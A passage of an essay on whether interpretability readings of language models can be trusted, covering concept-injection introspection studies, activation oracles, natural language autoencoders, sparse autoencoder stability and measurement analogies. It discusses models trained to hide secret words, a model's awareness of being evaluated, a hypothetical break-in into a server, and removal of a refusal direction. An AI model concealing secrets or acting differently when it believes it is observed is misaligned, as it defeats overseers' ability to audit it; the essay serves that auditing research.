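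With a success rate this low, a denial is only weak evidence that a pattern is absent. Suppose a pattern is present in half of all cases, and a model reports it in 20% of those cases and never reports one that is absent. A "yes" then proves the pattern is present. After a "no", the probability that it is present is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or 44%, only slightly below the original 50%. A false-alarm rate of zero is also hard to establish, since no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

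Lindsey also wanted the report to come from a representation of the thought *as* a thought. A model inclined to say "dust" might complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word without having registered anything about its own state. So he asked whether the model noticed an injection, because an inclination to say "dust" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". He calls this indirect evidence and says he hasn't demonstrated such representations.

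### Noticing without knowing what

Other researchers soon repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download, and by November 2026 Quanta Magazine was reporting on attempts to map this capacity. In the largest replication, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into a Qwen model and a Llama model. At the best layers, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. They identified the right concept in at most 13.9% and 12.9%, respectively. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

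Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers that named a specific concept, about three quarters were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had been reading the injected pattern imperfectly, we would expect related errors, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

They also replaced the model's usual earlier reply, "Ok", with the injected word, such as "Bread". This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. At one Qwen layer, correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest improvement in detection at any layer was from 22.7% to 34.1%.

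Some of the "yes" answers were also less specific than they seemed. With an injection at a layer and strength that worked well, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to detect a feeling of having hands. When asked about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow, it said "yes" in 16.3% of coherent answers. These rates were lower than for the real question, so the model does seem to detect some injections, but one "yes" from such a model is weak evidence of detection.

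*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how noticing works inside Gemma3-27B, another open model. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that promote the answer "no". Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which supports the view that noticing and naming are separate.

The study also contains a small example of the double hermeneutic. The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction associated with refusing requests, the share of injections the model reported rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. So a developer's view of how a model should talk about itself can change what the model reports, even if the state it is reporting on is the same.

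#### A prompt that imitates an injection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that Lindsey used only normal and injected trials, on which a model that detects changes to its activations gives the same answers as one that detects anything strange. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but nothing was injected into its activations.

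| Trial | If the model detects altered activations | If it detects anything unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | No | No |
| Injected pattern | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt about an obsession | No | Yes |

Models that had done well on Lindsey's version often reported an injection when they had only read the strange prompt. They couldn't reliably tell an injection from a strange prompt even when "the prompt was manipulated" was an available answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original test doesn't establish introspection, but not that the models lack it.

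They also doubt that any success rate could show that a model monitors itself. A one-line program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activations became unusually large might be right every time, yet few people would say that it represented its own states. To tell such a mechanism from self-monitoring, researchers would have to examine the model's internals, using the same methods that self-reports were supposed to replace.

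In another kind of experiment, researchers sort sentences into two groups using a model's activations, show the model some examples, and ask it to sort new ones. Success doesn't establish that the model has access to its activations, because Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well. The model could sort the sentences correctly just by reading them.

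### Training a model to answer for another

Researchers can also train a second model to put the first one's activations into words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the model they want to study. They insert activations from the original into the copy's input, together with a question in English, and train the copy to answer correctly. Their roughly one million training examples include questions about instructions the original model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text's properties, and requests to predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

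They tested these *activation oracles* on models with planted secrets. In one test, they used 20 models, each trained by other researchers to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Anyone can check an answer by comparing it with the secret word. The word wasn't in the text that produced the activations, so the oracle could not have found it by reconstructing that text.

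Most questions don't have this protection. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns of *text inversion*, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and then answers from the text. Suppose someone asks whether a model believes that a customer is lying. The oracle may recover the customer's complaint, conclude from it that he is lying, and answer "yes". That answer could be right about the customer without being based on what the model believed about him.

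An oracle's answers can also be too vague to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers had this problem. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, the concept may still be present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes a concept's presence from an oracle's ability to put it into words.

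*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) put the investigators' kind of question to an oracle: "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The researchers also asked it with the two options reversed and averaged the results, to cancel out any preference for whichever option came last. This doesn't test whether "believe" is the right word, because the researchers supplied that word and the oracle only had to choose between the options.

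### Descriptions that rebuild an activation

Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without them. This is the study that Anthropic presented as translating Claude's thoughts into text. One model, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation list *h* into an English description *V*(*h*). Another, the *reconstructor*, turns the description back into numbers. Training rewards the pair for making the error

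‖*R*(*V*(*h*)) − *h*‖

as small as possible, where *R* is the reconstructor. A low error shows that the description carries a lot of information about the activations. It doesn't show that the description is true, as an invented case with two activations makes clear.

| Text | Activations | Accurate description | Swapped description | Rebuilt from either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cake recipe | (1, 0) | "A recipe" | "A dog" | (1, 0) |
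| An article on greyhounds | (0, 1) | "A dog" | "A recipe" | (0, 1) |

If both models have learned the swapped code, the error is zero, just as it is with the accurate code. The training signal doesn't favor either code, so something else has to keep the words to their ordinary meanings. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both models first learn from activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text, so the verbalizer's English is initially based on Claude's reading of that text.

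*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much this start matters by having Claude write deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. Further training raised the descriptions' plausibility only from 0.08% to 0.7%. With the normal start, training lowered plausibility from 21% to 7.6%. In these experiments, rewarding accurate reconstruction did little to correct false descriptions and made reasonable ones worse. A larger training run might do better, but low reconstruction error alone is not a reason to believe a description.

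Tests with known answers are more encouraging. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used English essays by writers with nine native languages. A Qwen model had to identify each writer's native language from either the essay or descriptions of a few activations that the essay had produced. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model did better with the descriptions. So the descriptions contained something true that the model could not or would not say when it read the essay itself. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models trained to hide a secret word. For most of them, descriptions of how the activations changed after extra training revealed the word.

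Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method in safety audits and backed up their findings with independent methods. A description is best treated this way, as a suggestion to follow up.

### Words a model is ready to say

A translator trained to write good English may invent things. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid this problem with the *Jacobian lens*, a tool they calculate from the model itself. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's average effect on the model's eventual output across many contexts. It identifies concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes on to say them.

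As a simplified example, suppose raising one activation by 0.1 raises the later score for the word "done" by 0.05 in one context, 0.03 in another and 0.04 in a third. The average effect is 0.4 per unit, so an activation of 5 adds 2 to the score for "done". A Jacobian is a table of such rates. Researchers can apply the table to any new activations and list the words with the highest scores.

Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while it "introspected deeply". As the model wrote the numbers, the lens showed "countdown", then "half way", and later "AI" and "Claude". After "five" it showed "done". Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can try the technique.

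The list of words follows from the arithmetic. The claim that the model is ready to say them is causal, and researchers can test it by changing the activations, but they still have to interpret the list. "Countdown" is a strange word for counting upwards, so its appearance may only mean that the model has numbers in order. Chalmers's warning about active concepts also applies, since finding the word "exercise" during the break-in wouldn't show that the model believed the server was part of an exercise.

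### The experimenter's answer key

A model's report about its internals does not break the hermeneutic circle, because the report is another text that investigators have to interpret, even if it spares them from interpreting the activations themselves. When Claude Opus 4.1 compared an injected thought to a gentle intrusion, a reader had to decide what that meant and whether to believe it. Taylor's stubborn interlocutor could reject the report as easily as he rejected the original reading.

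Injection gives experimenters a better reply to skeptics who think that models invent all such reports. The experimenters know which pattern they added, so they can check the model's report against it. The model didn't know the list of 50 words, so it would rarely name the right one by luck. Skeptics have to explain the matches, whatever they think introspection is.

The answer key is also a description, and the experimenter chose it. Lindsey made one pattern by comparing text in capital letters with ordinary text, and labelled it "all caps". Opus 4.1 said the injected thought was about loudness or shouting. He accepted this as correct, but a strict marker might say the model had missed the capital letters. Researchers could test which description fits better by making one pattern from calm notices printed in capitals and another from scenes of shouting in ordinary type. If the model reports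 loudness only for the scenes of shouting, they would have to reconsider what the original pattern stood for. People would agree on how to sort those texts, so researchers could settle the matter without relying on the original label.

The key also covers only part of each report. Lindsey says he can verify that the model noticed an injection and named the concept, but he can't verify its remarks about how the thought felt. When he injected random patterns, the model noticed 9 out of 100. It offered names for them, but nobody knew what the patterns stood for, so he couldn't mark the names right or wrong. Names for the activations during the break-in can't be marked either, because nobody put those activations there or named them in advance.

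A method that does well on known patterns may still deserve some trust on unknown ones, but less when the unknown ones are of a different kind. A thermometer that is right at the freezing and boiling points of water is probably right in between because those temperatures lie on one scale, which "dust" and "the model believed that the server was real" do not. Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests how reports about past actions can go wrong. He put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before that word, the model accepted the reply as intentional. It was evidently relying on its earlier activations, which is encouraging, but it also said it had intended a word that Lindsey had chosen.

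*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out a similar gap in descriptions of a model as believing it is being tested. The usual checks would give the same results if the activations only recorded that the prompt looked artificial. The investigators could separate these possibilities by showing the model an odd-looking server along with convincing evidence that the server is real. If the model then treats the server as real but the verbalizer still writes that the model believes it is being tested, the description tracks how the prompt looks rather than what the model believes.

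## Checking a measure without a neutral standard

The investigators can't look up what the model believed about the server and compare it with the verbalizer's description. Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature, because they had to decide which thermometers were right before they had one they could trust.

### The thermometer

A simple thermometer works because a liquid expands as it warms. Its maker marks the liquid's level in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divides the space between them into equal steps. The middle mark is 50 degrees only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. To check this, someone would have to compare the level with the true temperature, which they would need a thermometer to find. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement*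 ("nomic" means "to do with laws").

Different liquids also gave different answers. Lecture notes on the book from NYU list these readings, in degrees Celsius:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three agree at 0 and 100 only because the makers fixed those points. In each row between them, at most one liquid can be right. In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc tested the liquids by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating the temperature of the mixture. Mercury's readings came closest to his calculations. But he had assumed that a degree of warming takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, which nobody could check without a trustworthy thermometer.

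In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, any two thermometers of that type must agree under the same conditions. He could test this *comparability* without knowing any true temperature. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass agreed at 0 and 100 °C but differed by several degrees at high temperatures, because the glass also expands, and different kinds expand differently. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air of different densities, so he preferred air.

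Comparability can rule out an instrument but can't show that one is right. Cold water hardly expands as it warms, and just above freezing it shrinks. All water thermometers share this fault, so they could agree perfectly and still be wrong. According to the notes from NYU, Regnault did not establish that air expands evenly, and he tested only up to about 340 degrees. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains, he could always have varied something else, so at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

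Chang thinks scientists improve a standard in rounds, a process he calls *epistemic iteration*. The HPS Podcast describes this as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct it. In each round, scientists use the old standard to support a new one, then let the new one overrule it. People first trusted thermometers because the liquid usually rose when they felt warmer. They then used thermometers to correct their feelings. If someone moves one hand from ice water and the other from hot water into the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second, and we believe the thermometer instead. Scientists later used Regnault's comparisons to correct mercury thermometers, and Lord Kelvin then defined temperature without relying on any particular substance.

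### A test of anxiety

Psychologists also measure things they can't observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl imagined a questionnaire whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation alone doesn't show what the questionnaire measures. One psychologist might say it measures proneness to anxiety, while a colleague says it measures academic ambition. They can test this by measuring how much students' palms sweat when they are worried about money instead, since academic ambition gives less reason to expect the same correlation there.

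A test has *construct validity* to the extent that it measures what its users say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl held that psychologists support a claim of validity with a network of predicted relations. For example, they might predict that scores on an anxiety test will rise before surgery, fall after treatment and correlate only weakly with vocabulary. No single result settles whether the test is valid, because if a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory of anxiety may be wrong, or the experimenters may have made a mistake. Duhem made a similar argument about physics.

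Their paper also describes a round of correction like Chang's. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists trusted the score and asked what had misled the teachers. This could be a way of protecting a bad test, so it counts as progress only if the test predicts other things better than the teachers do.

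Claims about neural networks have the same structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles because both are unseen things that researchers have to posit to explain what they see. Researchers who say that a direction stands for deception also need a set of connected predictions.

### When agreement is evidence

These cases suggest an argument for trusting readings that support one another:

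1. Researchers have no neutral standard for what an internal pattern represents, so they can check a reading only against other results, some of which are readings too.
2. Agreement between results supports a reading if the agreement would be unlikely were the reading wrong.
3. It would be unlikely if the methods could have disagreed, if they don't share the assumption that may be false, and if the reading also predicts cases that nobody used to arrive at it.
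4. Some readings meet these conditions.
5. So some readings deserve trust, even though nothing outside the whole set of results proves them.

The decipherment of Linear B met the conditions in premise 3 well. Passing several tests is much stronger evidence when the tests are independent. Suppose a correct description passes each of three tests 90% of the time, a wrong one passes each 20% of the time, and a description is initially as likely to be right as wrong. If the tests are independent, a wrong description passes all three only 0.8% of the time, and a description that passes all three has a 99% chance of being right. If the tests always pass or fail together, the second and third add nothing, and the chance is only 82%.

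Methods can be independent even when each is shaky. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much a piece of clay shrank. His scale put the melting point of silver at about 4,700 degrees Fahrenheit, when it is actually about 1,760. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring how much air expanded. Chang, quoted in NYU's notes, judged that each of their standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that their "main strength was in their agreement with each other". That agreement was a considerable strength because a mistake about cooling is unlikely to produce the same wrong number as a mistake about air.

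Even in careful physics, a set of readings can be coherent and wrong throughout. Millikan's oil drops gave values for the charge of the electron that agreed closely with one another, but his result was about 0.6% too low because he used the same faulty figure for the viscosity of air in every calculation. More drops would not have exposed the error. Physicists found it after they calculated the charge by a different method, using X-rays, and got a higher value.

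The critic is also right that agreement between methods adds no credibility if none of them has any on its own. If a test passes wrong descriptions as often as right ones, a description with a 50% chance of being right still has a 50% chance after passing three such tests. The philosopher Erik Olsson makes this point about witnesses, whose agreement proves nothing if each would have told the same story whether or not it was true. So the argument also needs the premise that each method is somewhat reliable on its own. For thermometers, people's sense of hot and cold gave some initial support for that premise. Interpretability researchers can get similar support by trying a method on networks where the answer is known, such as networks compiled from programs or trained to hold a secret word.

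### Three witnesses to the break-in

Suppose three results support the account that the model took the server for part of an exercise. A probe classifies the model's activations as "exercise", the verbalizer writes that the model thinks it is in a test, and the break-ins stop when the investigators remove the probe's direction.

These results may be less independent than they look. If the investigators trained the probe on transcripts in which only the exercises had made-up company names, the probe may have learned to detect made-up names. The intervention used the probe's direction, so it depends on the same labels. The verbalizer first learned from Claude's summaries of texts, and Claude may also have taken made-up names as a sign of a test. All three results could then agree because of the made-up names.

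The investigators could make the checks more independent by finding a direction with a sparse autoencoder, which doesn't use their labels, and by testing all three methods on a real company with an odd name. Probes, autoencoders and most steering experiments would still share the assumption that there are straight directions to find. The Othello experiments were stronger in this respect, because the researchers could check their edits against the rules of the game, which didn't depend on the probes.

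### Autoencoders with different random starts

Researchers have applied something close to Regnault's test to sparse autoencoders. Training begins from random weights, so they can train two autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the starting weights, and compare the dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two dictionaries one-to-one to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two features' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

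An autoencoder has one direction for detecting each feature and another for rebuilding activations from it. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it matched the same feature in the other autoencoder on both directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, two autoencoders for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run.

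Some of the unshared features had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. So a high description score is weak evidence that a second autoencoder would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

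Later results are more favourable for some features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They used a looser test, counting a feature as reappearing in another run if that run contained any feature with a similar rebuilding direction. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often.

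Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the possible activations in every run, so they were not simply noise, but different runs divided the region differently. Two surveyors can likewise describe every point in a field, one by its distance north and east and the other by its distance along two hedges. The overlap between runs supports the claim that the network uses the region, but not that it uses one particular direction within it. Researchers also have to decide whether to ignore the differences between runs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers who study a phenomenon across random starts implicitly treat whatever is specific to one start as noise.

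Agreement between runs also catches a failure that scores for descriptions can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although descriptions of its features could still score highly. But their runs shared the same activations, in the same order, and the same design, so agreement between them can't justify those choices. Changing the design changes the stability:

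| Type of autoencoder | Variation in activations explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises the total strength of active features | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the 64 strongest features | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Learns a threshold for each feature | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable type reconstructs the activations worst. Its instances could agree with each other, as water thermometers can, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

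Training on more data makes autoencoders agree more, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, strict matches rose from 2% of features with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet even the smaller runs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the largest. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a run on a random fraction of the data will approach the same features as a run on all of it as the amount of data grows. One condition is that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features, which people who doubt the method dispute.

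### The crossword

Researchers can also look for agreement within a single network, the idea behind Cammarata's comparison with a crossword. In passages that thezvi quotes, he expects neurons to get easier to explain as researchers explain more of them, and thinks bigger models help because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise.

A network's weights connect descriptions of its features much as crossing squares connect the answers in a crossword. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described a car detector in InceptionV1 that responded to windows at the top of an image region and wheels at the bottom. If someone had described the wheel detector as a coin detector, its connection to the car detector would have been hard to explain. Nobody chose the weights to suit the descriptions, so the agreement between them is evidence that the descriptions are right.

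But descriptions fit together more loosely than letters in a crossword do. A crossing square accepts one letter out of 26, while "round things" would explain the car detector's weights almost as well as "wheels". Researchers may also make the same mistake in every description. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons for poses that cars, dogs and other objects share, and that to his knowledge no one had noticed them. He often makes progress by asking how he would describe a neuron if he couldn't use groups of nouns. If he is right, researchers had been wrongly naming neurons after objects throughout one of the most closely studied networks. The cat-and-car neuron was one example, and checking descriptions against their neighbours had not revealed the mistake.

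A crossword can also have two solutions. On 5 November 1996, the day of the US presidential election, the *New York Times* printed one with a clue about the next day's lead story. The answer could be "Clinton elected" or "Bob Dole elected", because every crossing clue worked with either name. A black Halloween animal, for example, could be a cat or a bat. Solvers who agreed on all the other squares still had to wait for the election result to know which name was right.

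Researchers could measure how much a neuron's neighbours constrain its description. They would hide the neuron's activations and give a describer only the weights and the descriptions of the neurons connected to it. The describer would write a description, and a judge would use it to predict the hidden activations. The researchers would then repeat this with the neighbours' descriptions shuffled. If the real descriptions led to much better predictions than the shuffled ones, the result would support the crossword argument, since the shuffled descriptions could have done just as well.

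### Criteria for grading a claim

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues propose five criteria for judging interpretability methods and findings. They recommend reporting all five so that researchers can't report only the ones that favor their work.

| Criterion | Example of a measurement | Where someone has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance a method gives to a component matches the effect of changing it | Choosing which output stands for the behaviour |
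| Completeness | How much performance remains when reconstructed activations replace the originals | Choosing texts that represent the behaviour |
| Stability | Whether different random starts or rewordings of a prompt give the same finding | Deciding whether a reworded prompt means the same |
| Causal validity | How much performance falls without the component, and how much remains with only that component | Deciding which prompts show the behaviour |
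| Human interpretability | Whether people predict the model better after reading the explanation | Reading the explanation |

A program can calculate each of the first four once someone has chosen the prompts and how to score the output. As an example of completeness, suppose a model's average prediction error is 3.0, rises to 7.0 when researchers set a layer's activations to zero, and is 3.4 when they use the autoencoder's reconstruction instead. The reconstruction recovers (7.0 − 3.4) / (7.0 − 3.0), or 90%, of the lost performance. People will agree about the prompts and the scoring if the behaviour is answering "Paris", but they may disagree if it is sycophancy.

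Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements are not the only correct ones and that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary. A finding may do well on one criterion and poorly on another. They report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. They also report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and someone has to decide whether that is enough for a given purpose.

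Human interpretability depends on readers by definition, but it may be possible to score it without knowing how they interpret an explanation. If people predict a model's answers correctly 60% of the time without an explanation and 74% with it, the explanation has improved their accuracy by 14 percentage points. A false description can also improve predictions. For example, describing a wheel detector as a detector of "round things" would help someone predict when it responds.

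The words in a description affect the first four scores only by influencing which tests researchers choose. If researchers renamed a "deception" direction "fiction" and repeated the same tests on the same prompts, all four scores would stay the same. The new name could change the scores only if it led them to try new prompts, such as a truthful short story or a lie in a business letter.
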